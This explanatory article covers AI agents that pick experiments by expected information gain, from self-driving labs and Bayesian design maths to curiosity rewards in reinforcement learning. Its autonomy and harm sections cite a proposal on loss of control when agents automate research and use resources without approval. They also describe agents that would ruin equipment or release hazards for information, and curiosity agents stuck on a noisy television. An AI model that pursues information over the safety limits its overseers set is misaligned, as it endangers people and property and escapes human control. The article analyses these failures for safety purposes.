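# AI systems that choose and run their own experiments by expected information gain, and the safety of letting them

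## How an AI system can choose and run its own experiments

In autonomous experimentation, software chooses an experiment, runs it, and learns from the result before choosing the next one. An experiment here is any action an AI system takes at least partly to learn from the outcome, such as heating a sample in a furnace or running a piece of code to see whether it crashes. A facility where software chooses the experiments and machines do the physical work is usually called a self-driving laboratory.

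An early example is Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Any such system needs a rule for choosing between experiments. One rule ranks them by expected information gain, the amount by which each experiment should reduce the system's uncertainty on average.

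### One round of the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants to know at what temperature the crystal structure of a new ceramic changes. A program controls a furnace and an X-ray instrument that can tell the old structure from the new one. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on and takes readings from (the furnace, the instrument, and the ceramic) is called its environment.

The agent starts from a set of hypotheses, such as four that place the change at 200, 400, 600 or 800 °C. If nothing favours one over another, each gets a probability of one quarter. These starting probabilities are called the prior. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty as the average amount of information, in bits, needed to identify the correct hypothesis. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and four equally likely hypotheses have two.

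The agent then lists candidate experiments and predicts the result of each under every hypothesis. A fresh sample heated to 500 °C would show the new structure if the change comes at 200 or 400 °C, and the old structure if it comes at 600 or 800 °C. At 300 °C, only the 200-degree hypothesis predicts the new structure. At 100 °C, all four hypotheses predict the same reading, so the agent would learn nothing from that run. The part of the agent that produces these predictions is called its world model. A small table is enough here, but in larger systems the world model is often a neural network that learns from the agent's past actions how the surroundings respond.

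The agent can now score the candidate experiments before running any of them. The 500 °C run would remove one of the two bits of uncertainty whatever the result. The 300 °C run would have a one-in-four chance of settling the question and would otherwise leave three hypotheses, so it would remove about 0.8 bits on average. The agent therefore ranks 500 °C first. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) emphasize this ability to score an action in advance. They contrast it with methods in which an agent finds something new by chance, receives a bonus for it, and only then explores further in the same place.

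The best single experiment is not always the best start to a series. King gives the ideal rule, which accounts for every possible sequence of experiments and outcomes until no hypotheses remain to distinguish, but notes that it is intractable to compute in general. Working systems therefore use approximations, and often evaluate only the next experiment.

The agent then runs its first choice. Software turns "500 °C" into instructions for the furnace, the furnace heats the sample, and the X-ray instrument returns a reading. Suppose the reading shows the old structure. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that reading if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. With a perfect instrument, the 200 °C and 400 °C hypotheses fall to zero and the other two rise to 50% each. If the instrument misreads one sample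 in ten, the 200 °C and 400 °C hypotheses keep 5% each and the others get 45% each. These revised probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next round, in which 700 °C ranks first. The loop continues until the question is settled or the budget runs out.

This account assumes that the equipment ran the experiment the agent requested. If the furnace's sensor has drifted and the sample only reached 380 °C, the 400-degree hypothesis also predicts the old structure, and the agent was wrong to rule it out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that experiment through physical equipment, treats this mismatch as a basic problem. Unless the record includes the condition the equipment actually produced, the agent will interpret the result as if its command had been carried out exactly. The review also separates failed runs from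 valid negative results, because a dropped sample provides evidence about the robot but not about the material.

Choosing experiments carefully makes learning more efficient. King reports that the original Robot Scientist's selection method was competitive with human choices and substantially more efficient than choosing at random or always running the cheapest test. A more recent system, BATCHIE, chooses which drug combinations to test to learn how cells respond across the whole range of combinations. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after observing about 4% of the possible experiments.

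### Curiosity as a goal and information as a means

Much of the work on curious machines uses the language of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward here is just a number the agent receives after an action. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes a cycle in which the agent acts in some state and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has done and observed so far, such as "run whichever temperature should teach the most". Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

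An agent's behavior depends on where its reward comes from. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as a score in a game. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, for novelty or for learning. Aubret and colleagues compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. An agent can have both kinds of reward at once. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) splits the reward into an external part, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, and an internal part that the agent earns whenever its world model improves. The simplest version adds the two.

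Suppose the laboratory wants the ceramic for a part that will never get hotter than 300 °C. After the first run, with a perfect instrument, only 600 and 800 °C remain possible, and the part is safe either way. An agent that seeks information because it helps with the task has no reason to run another experiment. An agent with curiosity as its final goal can still gain one bit, so it will heat another sample to 700 °C. Xu and colleagues make the general point by calling information gain an "intermediate objective", since a measurement can separate two models without changing any decision if both models lead to the same choice.

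Animals often behave as though they value information for its own sake. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty but will cross a floor that gives painful shocks to explore new areas, and rhesus monkeys that give up some of their juice to learn the outcome of a gamble even when they can't use the information. Nagel interprets this as a desire for knowledge itself, but some psychologists attribute it only to a drive for stimulation.

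Most laboratory systems in use today choose experiments to serve a task. According to King, the most widely used method in self-driving laboratories is Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the conditions that give the best result, such as the highest yield of a reaction. It tests conditions its model is uncertain about only when doing so may help it find the optimum. The behaviour of these laboratories is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that values learning for its own sake would behave.

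Both traditions date back to at least the 1950s. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Claude Shannon's theory of communication with a prior, for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who had studied exploratory behaviour since 1947, gathered the research on it in *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) and complained that psychology had neglected the subject for years. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates his first curious agent to 1990. Its reward was proportional to its world model's prediction errors. A 1991 version rewarded expected improvements in prediction instead, and a 1995 version rewarded the distance between prior and posterior. Also in 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues first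 let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, and Adam followed in the 2000s. In the 2020s, Coscientist used language models to plan and carry out chemistry experiments, and The AI Scientist used them to take machine-learning studies from idea to finished paper.

### How much the agent decides

These systems differ greatly in how much they leave to people. At the cautious end, the software only suggests hypotheses and experiments, while people choose the question, select among the suggestions, and approve each test. This arrangement is level 2 on King's scale of scientific autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5.

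With more freedom, the agent picks and runs tests to answer a question that a person has set. This is King's level 3, and the ceramic agent would be at this level if nobody checked each temperature. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, describes a similar arrangement for research done on computers. The researcher writes a plan with goals, constraints and a list of what has already failed. The agent then works for hours or days without waiting for human input between experiments, under standing rules such as changing one variable at a time. According to the guide, an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, particularly when the plan lacks detail.

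The most autonomous agents also choose the question and run their tests without asking for approval. Few published systems have this much autonomy. The AI Scientist worked within a subfield that the user had named, and the team behind its second version chose which finished papers to submit to a workshop. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people set only a broad area and filtered nothing. The AI formulated its own questions, and all five runs completed experiments, writing, AI review and revision.

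Among these arrangements, more autonomy does not necessarily mean more danger. The five runs used local computation on a laptop, so the agent could do little damage even though it had a great deal of say over its question. An agent with a narrow question and control of a furnace could do more harm. A laboratory could also let an agent choose its own questions and still have a person approve every test. Xu and colleagues describe autonomy by asking who sets the objective, who picks the next experiment, who physically carries it out and who judges the evidence, since the answers can differ within one system. King wants risk reported separately from the level of autonomy.

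*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how far AI companies have passed decisions to their own agents, uses two separate scales for a similar reason. The first measures how much of the research agents have automated. The second measures what agents can use without human approval, starting with computing power for experiments. According to the proposal, the risk of losing control is most severe when both are high, and the leading companies are moving quickly in that direction.

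### Who accounts for damage

If the ceramic gave off a toxic vapour above 450 °C, the 500-degree run would still rank first, because the vapour doesn't change how evenly the possible readings divide the hypotheses, which determines the score. If the agent also had hypotheses about vapour, the run might score even higher, since a release would be informative. A person or a separate safeguard therefore has to account for the harm.

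Schmidhuber's 2006 paper assumes that building a world model is good and deliberately leaves out the risk that "curiosity may kill the cat". That simplification is reasonable for a theory of learning but poor for a laboratory because, as King observes, a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard, while a false sentence is merely undesirable.

King's remedy is to count safety and environmental risk as part of an experiment's cost, along with time and materials, so that the agent looks for the greatest scientific value under its constraints and not simply for the most information. Xu and colleagues write such a cost as a weighted sum, λC + ρR + χI, where C is resources, R is modelled risk and I is irreversible change. They keep mandatory interlocks and exposure limits outside the sum, so that no amount of expected learning can override them. Letting a person refuse an experiment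 before it runs adds another check but slows the loop down.

A penalty inside the score depends on an estimate of R, and choosing better weights cannot fix a bad estimate. If the estimate comes from the agent's own world model, it will be least reliable where the model has the least data, which is often where experiments are expected to yield the most information.

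## Ranking experiments by expected information gain

The furnace agent in the ceramic example ranked temperatures by how many bits of uncertainty each run should remove. The same rule works for any experiment. Let θ stand for whatever the agent wants to learn, x for an experiment it could run, and y for the outcome. H(θ) is the entropy of the agent's current beliefs about θ, and H(θ | y, x) is the entropy that would remain after it ran x and saw y. Averaging over the outcomes that the agent's model predicts gives the score:

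EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, x)]

E_y averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by p(y | x), the probability the agent currently assigns to it. An outcome can leave the agent less certain than before, but the average reduction in uncertainty is never negative. Other measures of an experiment's worth would fit the same framework. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on EIG because it is the most common and typically performs best.

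An entropy is itself an average of logarithms, so the formula amounts to averaging log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) over all the hypotheses and outcomes the agent considers possible. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). Putting the second ratio in place of the first gives another way to calculate the same number:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | θ, x)]

This quantity is the mutual information between θ and y. The first term is the agent's current uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true θ. Randomness unrelated to θ contributes equally to both terms and cancels, so an experiment that produces pure noise scores zero.

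### A machine with four possible faults

A machine has one of four equally likely faults, so the agent starts with two bits of uncertainty. The agent can choose among six tests.

| Test | What it does | Outcome entropy (bits) | Outcome entropy if the fault were known | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Separates faults 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A′ | Separates faults 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
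| B | Shows whether the fault is number 1 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |
| C | Same as A, but wrong one time in ten | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| D | Reads a display that shows a random number from 1 to 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E | Dismantles the machine, which reveals the fault and ruins the machine | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Tests A and A′ halve the list whatever the result, so each gains one bit. Test B, like the 300 °C run, either identifies the answer or leaves three possibilities, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. The second formula gives this more quickly, as the entropy of a result that has a one-in-four chance.

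Test C leaves the same split of 45, 45, 5 and 5% as the X-ray instrument that misread one sample in ten. That distribution has 1.469 bits of entropy, so the test gains 0.531 bits. A 10% error rate therefore removes nearly half of test A's value. If the errors are independent, a second run of C adds only about 0.211 bits, so two runs of C still gain less than one run of A.

Test D has by far the least predictable outcome, so an agent that ranked tests by outcome entropy alone would keep choosing to read the display. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) identifies this mistake in an older method called maximum entropy sampling. The method is sound when every measurement is equally noisy, but otherwise it can keep returning to the noisiest measurements because it doesn't separate the model's uncertainty from the instrument's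 noise.

Test E ranks first because it would yield the most information any test could here, but the formula doesn't account for the loss of the machine. Running A and then A′ would identify the fault just as surely, and the machine could still be repaired.

### Planning several tests ahead

Whichever way test A comes out, two faults remain, and A′ separates them, for a total gain of two bits. More generally, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Adaptive Design* that the expected information from a series of experiments is the expected sum of the gains at each step, with each gain calculated from the agent's beliefs at that point.

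An agent that evaluates only the next test picks E, which yields two bits rather than one. An agent that plans two tests ahead finds a tie, because both routes yield two bits, so looking ahead is not enough by itself to protect the machine. The result changes if there is a second question that only a working machine can answer, such as whether it overheats under load, and the agent has time for three tests. Starting with E then yields two bits in total, while A, A′ and a load test yield three. The one-step agent still dismantles the machine. The agent that plans ahead leaves it intact, but only because it has more to learn from it.

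Choosing experiments one step at a time can give poor results even when everything works as intended. Foster and colleagues give the example of placing two cuts on a line so that the pieces are as even as possible. The best pair of cuts is at one third and two thirds, but someone choosing one cut at a time would put the first in the middle and then have to put the second at a quarter or three-quarters. The researchers found the same effect when using two measurements to search for a hidden signal source along a line. The best single measurement is at the centre of the prior, but the policy they trained for two measurements makes its first measurement to one side of the centre.

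How much an agent loses by looking only one step ahead depends on the problem. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, discuss the favourable case, in which tests are noise-free and the agent wants to identify exactly one hypothesis. The expected cost of choosing tests one step ahead is then at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For four equally likely faults, that factor is about 2.4. Finding a plan with a substantially better guarantee is computationally intractable in general.

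The guarantee no longer holds when only some distinctions between faults matter. Suppose one spare part repairs faults 1 and 4, another repairs faults 2 and 3, and the agent only wants to know which part to order, so it has one bit of uncertainty. Tests A and A′ together identify the part, but either one alone gives no information about it, because each result leaves one fault of each kind. Test B gives 0.311 bits about the part, so with dismantling ruled out, a one-step agent starts with B and needs 2.25 tests on average, compared with two if it used A and A′. The loss is small here, but Golovin and colleagues show that with n hypotheses it can grow roughly in proportion to n/log n.

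Their remedy is to link every pair of hypotheses that require different answers and score each test by how many links it is expected to break. A link breaks when either of its hypotheses is ruled out. In the spare-part problem there are four links. Test A always breaks three and B breaks 2.5 on average, so the agent starts with A. Choosing the highest-scoring test at each step keeps a guarantee like the earlier one, with a cost of at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible. To handle noise, the same method replaces each hypothesis with a group of copies, one for every pattern of errors the tests might make, and the agent only has to find the right group.

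### Estimating the score when the sums are too large

Six tests and four faults fit in a table, but a model of a chemical reaction may have a dozen continuous parameters and a continuous range of outcomes. The hard part is then computing p(y | x), the overall probability of an outcome, because it is an average over every hypothesis. The agent has to compute a new average for every outcome it considers, and then take its logarithm.

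The traditional method, nested Monte Carlo, samples twice. The agent draws a hypothesis θₙ from its prior and simulates an outcome yₙ. It then draws M more hypotheses θ′ₙₘ to estimate how probable that outcome was overall. After N rounds the estimate is

(1/N) Σₙ log [ p(yₙ | θₙ, x) / ((1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θ′ₙₘ, x)) ]

For any finite M, this estimate is too high on average. The inner average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers a logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The inner average is in the denominator, so its low logarithm raises the score. The true value for test C is 0.531 bits. One inner sample gives an average estimate of 1.27 bits, which is more than even an error-free version of the test could yield. Two samples give 0.90 bits and ten give 0.58.

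The method is also slow. It needs N × M evaluations, and Rainforth and colleagues report that its typical error shrinks at best with the cube root of the amount of computation, compared with the square root for ordinary sampling. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times the computation instead of a hundred. If an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, the agent can avoid this problem by going through them one by one. Rainforth and colleagues also describe a more recent scheme that removes the bias and restores the square-root rate, though each sample can take a lot of computation.

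Much of the work in nested sampling is redundant, because similar outcomes have similar probabilities and the method estimates each from scratch. Adam Foster's team had already exploited this in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), which introduces four estimators that learn an approximation once and reuse it:

- Approximating the overall outcome probability p(y | x) gives an upper bound on EIG.
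- Approximating the posterior p(θ | y, x) gives a lower bound, and the gap measures how far the approximation is from the true posterior.
- Using an approximate posterior to pick better inner samples for nested Monte Carlo gives an upper bound that tightens to the true value as the samples increase, even if the approximation is imperfect.
- Approximating both p(y | x) and p(y | θ, x) suits simulators that can produce outcomes but cannot calculate their probabilities. The result is not a bound in either direction.

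All four reach the square-root rate if the approximation can represent the true distribution. If it can't, all but the third can converge to a wrong value. Lower bounds are more practical when the agent is also searching for the best experiment, because improving the approximation and improving the experiment both raise the bound, so one optimisation can do both. With an upper bound, improving the approximation lowers the bound while improving the experiment raises it.

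Even a fast estimate may take too long if the agent has to repeat it after every result. Deep Adaptive Design moves the computation to before the first experiment. Foster and colleagues train a neural network on simulated series of experiments. They draw a hypothesis, use the network to choose experiments, simulate the outcomes, and adjust the network to increase a lower bound on the information gained from the whole series. The trained network takes the experiments and outcomes so far and returns the next experiment without calculating a posterior.

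In one test the network had 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources on a plane. It learned to search in a spiral, then take a cluster of readings once it found a strong signal. It chose all 30 locations in about 0.05 seconds, while a conventional method that optimised each step took 8,963 seconds, or about two and a half hours. The network also gained more information, with bounds of 10.9 and 12.4 on the total, against 8.8 and 9.1 for the conventional method. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because the conventional method has to approximate the posterior at every step, which it can do badly, and does not plan ahead.

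However, the network can only be as good as the simulations it trained on. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose questions in a similar way. They calculate the reward with a separate model, not from the language model's own beliefs, so a poor initial understanding of the problem does not corrupt the training signal.

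### Choosing what to learn about

The formula does not specify what θ is, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. In machine learning, θ is often the full set of parameters of a model in training, x is an unlabelled example, and y is the label that a person would give it. Houlsby and colleagues call the resulting score, which is the second form of EIG, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). A high score means that the plausible parameter settings each predict a label confidently but disagree with one another, so their averaged prediction is uncertain. The second form also takes less computation, because it needs only the current posterior, while the first would need a new posterior for every possible label of every example.

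*Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses BALD to choose which galaxy images people should label next. BALD gives a high score to an image that some versions of the model confidently classify as spiral and others confidently classify as smooth, and a low score to a blurred image for which every version's prediction is uncertain.

But most people who train a model want good predictions and care little about its parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that data can be highly informative about the parameters and still barely improve the predictions that matter. Its example is an unknown curve on which nearby points are similar and distant points are nearly independent, and only the stretch between 0 and 1 matters. An agent that measures the curve at widely spaced points far from that stretch learns something new about the curve each time.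 As the points grow more numerous and more distant, the total information about the curve goes to infinity, while the information about the relevant stretch goes to zero.

Their alternative is expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The agent imagines that it will have to predict the label y* of an input x* drawn at random from the inputs it cares about, and scores a candidate x by how much its label should reduce uncertainty about y*:

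EPIG(x) = E_x*[I(y; y* | x, x*)]

where I is mutual information. In an artificial classification problem with 100,000 unlabelled examples and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than choosing at random, because it kept picking examples at the far edges of the data. EPIG dealt well with the same pool. A larger pool made BALD worse, since it contained more oddities to pick. The gap was also wide when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. On several ordinary datasets the two methods were closer, and on some they tied. EPIG needs some idea of which inputs matter, though in the digit experiments it still did well when it used the unlabelled pool as a stand-in.

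Scientists often do want the model itself, and then θ can include the form of an equation as well as its constants. For example, a drug might slow an enzyme by competing with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. The equations for these two mechanisms can both fit the first measurements but predict different reaction rates when that molecule is plentiful. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits the score into information about which equation is right and information about the constants within each equation. In its simulated experiments, choosing by the sum worked better than choosing by either part alone.

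### Costs and decisions

Experiments also differ in cost, and the usual adjustment is to divide EIG by it, as Golovin and colleagues do. If test A takes ten minutes and B takes five, A yields 0.1 bits a minute and B about 0.16, so B moves ahead. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) proves that this rule is optimal in the limit of a very large budget, under conditions that include bounded costs. The proof has little bearing on an agent that can run only five experiments. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* mentions another option, which is to subtract the cost, but then someone has to decide how many minutes a bit is worth.

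Recent systems add hard limits on total cost. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) divides predictive information by a cost that depends on where the agent takes a measurement, and stops when the total cost reaches a budget. It plans during the run partly because policies trained in advance would need extensive retraining whenever the costs changed. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) uses a similar score for research plans, which may leave details open. It scores each interpretation of a plan by its information per unit of cost, or zero if that interpretation exceeds the budget, and bases the plan's score on the average. Checking each interpretation catches those that exceed the budget even when the plan's average cost is within it.

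Dividing by cost corrects only for what the cost includes. If dismantling the machine also takes ten minutes, test E yields 0.2 bits a minute and ranks first again, because the cost doesn't include the value of the machine.

Even a free test can be informative and useless, as the 700 °C run was for a part that would never get hotter than 300 °C. Decision theorists measure usefulness by the value of information, which compares the best an agent can expect to do after an experiment with the best it can expect to do now:

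VOI(x) = E_y[max_a E(U(a, θ) | y, x)] − max_a E(U(a, θ))

Here a is an action and U(a, θ) is its payoff if θ is true. In the example of the two spare parts, suppose that ordering the right part is worth £100 and ordering the wrong one is worth nothing. Without a test, either order has an expected payoff of £50. Test A gives one bit about the fault but leaves the expected payoff at £50, so its value is zero. Test B gives 0.811 bits and raises the expected payoff to £75, so its value is £25. EIG therefore ranks A above B, while the value of information ranks B above A.

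*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), which combines hypothesis generation with the choice of experiments, treats expected information gain as a special case of the value of information.

In this decision, the agent reports a probability for each hypothesis, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it reported for the true one. The agent does best by reporting its posterior, and the value of an experiment then equals its EIG.

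Houlsby and colleagues give several reasons to use EIG even when the data will inform a decision. The value of information often takes a lot of computation to calculate. The payoffs may be unknown when the agent collects the data, or the same data may have to serve many purposes, and in exploratory work there may be no payoff to specify. In their comparisons, BALD did well against decision-theoretic methods that had more information and needed much more computing time. Looking only one step ahead is also a problem for the value of information. In the spare-part problem, it gives A and A′ a value of zero each, although the pair is worth £50.

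### When the hypotheses are wrong

Every number so far comes from the agent's own list of hypotheses and its own probabilities. Suppose the machine's real problem is a loose cable, which is not on the list but gives the same readings as fault 1 on tests A and A′. After those two tests, the agent assigns fault 1 a probability of 1. Test B checks for fault 1 directly, so it would come out negative and expose the error. But the agent assigns a probability of 1 to a positive result, so B scores zero, as does every other test, and the agent stops with a wrong answer and no measured uncertainty.

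Rainforth and colleagues warn that this kind of error does more damage here than in ordinary statistics, because the faulty model also decides which data to collect. Their example is an agent that assumes a straight-line relationship. Whatever the prior, the most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range. If the true relationship bends in the middle, the agent never discovers this because it never measures there. The data may also be poorly suited to later analysis with a different model. They describe research on these failures and their remedies as limited, and advise that simpler rules of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

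More data does not solve the problem by itself because, as Yuh and colleagues point out, updating the probabilities of listed equations cannot add a missing one. Their system looks for patterns in what the current equations fail to explain and passes those patterns to a language model, which proposes new equations. Murphy's agent tests its best model on a new experiment, or on all the data so far, and extends the list if the errors are too large. This check can detect a wrong model only if it includes an experiment on which that model fails. In the loose cable example, the agent would have to run test B even though the test's score is zero.

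A wrong prior is less serious if it gives the truth some probability. Suppose old repair records lead the agent to give fault 1 a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, when all four are equally common. The agent's beliefs then contain only 0.24 bits of uncertainty, so no test can score higher than that. If it runs B and the result is negative, it corrects its beliefs at once and treats the other three faults as equally likely. But if it is instructed to skip any test worth less than 0.3 bits, it will run none and order the part for fault 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) makes the related point that an error in updating after one experiment carries over into the choice of the next, because each score depends on current beliefs.

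The score can also mislead an agent whose hypotheses and probabilities are all correct. Suppose the machine keeps a log of 20 settings, each equally likely to be on or off and none related to the fault. If θ covers everything about the machine, reading the log yields 20 bits, ten times as much as learning the fault. Subtracting noise does not help, because the settings are stable and the log records them accurately. Dividing by the time each experiment takes makes the problem worse if the log is quick to read.

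Houlsby and colleagues treat such details as nuisance parameters. The agent keeps them in its model because they may affect the outcomes, but it averages over them and counts only information about the other unknowns, so the log scores zero. Somebody has to decide beforehand which unknowns are nuisance parameters, and that is easier for a machine with four faults than for an agent exploring surroundings that nobody has described to it.

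## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

An agent learning a video game from the picture on the screen has no short list of hypotheses like the four faults. Its uncertainty covers every weight of a neural network, and an exact EIG calculation over all of them before each move is out of reach. Researchers in reinforcement learning use cheaper substitutes, which the agent calculates after each action as an intrinsic reward and adds to the task reward:

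r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic

The coefficient β sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried a range of values on a standard problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. The agent put exploring ahead of the task when β was too high, and the bonus made no difference when β was too low. A wide range in between worked well.

The bonus matters most when task rewards are rare, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward to learn from. If a goal takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, random moves will succeed about once in a million attempts. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it in any trial, while those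 with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

Most curiosity rewards also fade. An agent gets a smaller reward for its tenth visit to a room than for its first, so it has to look elsewhere. The methods measure different things, so their rewards fade for different reasons.

### Prediction error and the noisy-TV problem

The simplest reward is the size of the world model's mistake. If the agent is in state s and takes action a, its model f predicts what will come next, and the agent compares this with the state s′ that it actually observes:

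r_intrinsic = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

Schmidhuber's first curious agent worked this way. Its design assumed that the model would improve wherever its error was high, which Schmidhuber (2008) later called optimistic in *Driven by Compression Progress*.

Prediction error is easiest to compare with EIG when the model gives probabilities, because the error is then the surprisal, −log p(s′ | s, a), with squared error as a special case. The average surprisal of a well-calibrated model is the entropy of the outcome. EIG subtracts the part of this entropy due to noise, but prediction error does not, so an agent rewarded for prediction error makes the same mistake as one that keeps reading test D's random numbers.

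In reinforcement learning, this mistake is known as the noisy-TV problem. Suppose an agent rewarded for its prediction errors is exploring a house and finds a remote control that puts a random picture on a television with each press. At first its errors are high everywhere, so it wanders widely. As its world model trains, the errors in the hallway and the kitchen shrink. The error on the television stays high, because the model can do no better than predict the average of all the pictures. Pressing the remote soon earns more reward than opening any new door, so the learning algorithm makes pressing it more likely, and the agent stops exploring.

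A fair coin has the same effect on a smaller scale. However often the agent flips it, the next flip still carries one bit of surprisal. Uncertainty that no amount of data can remove is called aleatoric. EIG counts only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that data can remove.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

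One response is to change what the model has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of each leaf, and the leaves make no difference to the agent. So the researchers trained a network to look at two successive frames and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network has no incentive to encode anything its actions do not influence. With φ(s) for this encoding, φ̂(s′) for the prediction of the next one and η for a scaling factor, the reward is

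r_intrinsic = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The encoding omits the leaves, but it may keep a television that the agent controls with a remote, because a new picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. One of the agents in the maze with the television used this encoding, and the television slowed it down as well.

The problem can also arise in environments that weren't designed to cause it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a prediction-error agent on a version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so its prediction error there never went away.

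### Learning progress and compression progress

Because prediction errors can stay high forever, the agent can instead be rewarded for reducing them. This reward, called learning progress, is the model's error on an event before an update minus its error on the same event afterwards. The agent gets a reward for exploring a kitchen only while the model is still learning the layout. It gets none for watching the television once the model has settled on predicting the average picture, because the error has stopped falling.

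Schmidhuber expresses the same idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores its whole history and earns a reward for each bit it saves by finding a regularity in it. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that compresses many records of falling apples. The agent can save nothing in a permanently dark room, because its history is already as short as it can be, or when facing white noise, because there is no pattern to find.

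Compression progress is close to information gain. Houthooft and colleagues show that if the agent's approximate beliefs match the exact posterior, compression progress equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its beliefs before and after the observation. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. Information gain compares the same two distributions in the opposite order. In the researchers' experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

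Learning progress was hard to measure for a long time because it is a small difference between two noisy errors, and the direct method requires keeping the old model and running it alongside the new one. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards an agent for improvements in its world model without keeping a copy of the old model. The agent records the world model's errors and trains a second network to predict them. After the world model's next update, the reward for a step is the second network's prediction of the old model's error, minus the new model's actual error. On a television that never becomes more predictable, the two errors are about equal, so the reward is close to zero.

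The paper also proves that, with Gaussian noise and some simplifying assumptions, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that either is zero only when the other is. This is only a lower bound, so a large reward does not guarantee a large information gain. In tests with added noise, on images of digits, a 3D maze and Atari games, the reward settled faster than those of competing methods. The agent also visited more of the maze and scored higher in the Atari games.

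### Counts and random networks

A third approach rewards the agent for being in unfamiliar states, without using predictions about what actions do. In a small environment, the agent can count its visits N(s) to each state and receive a reward of 1/√N(s), so the reward for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the reward for the first.

Counting fails in large environments. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Even with ten bins for each number, a table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries. Video games rarely show exactly the same screen twice, so almost every count would be zero.

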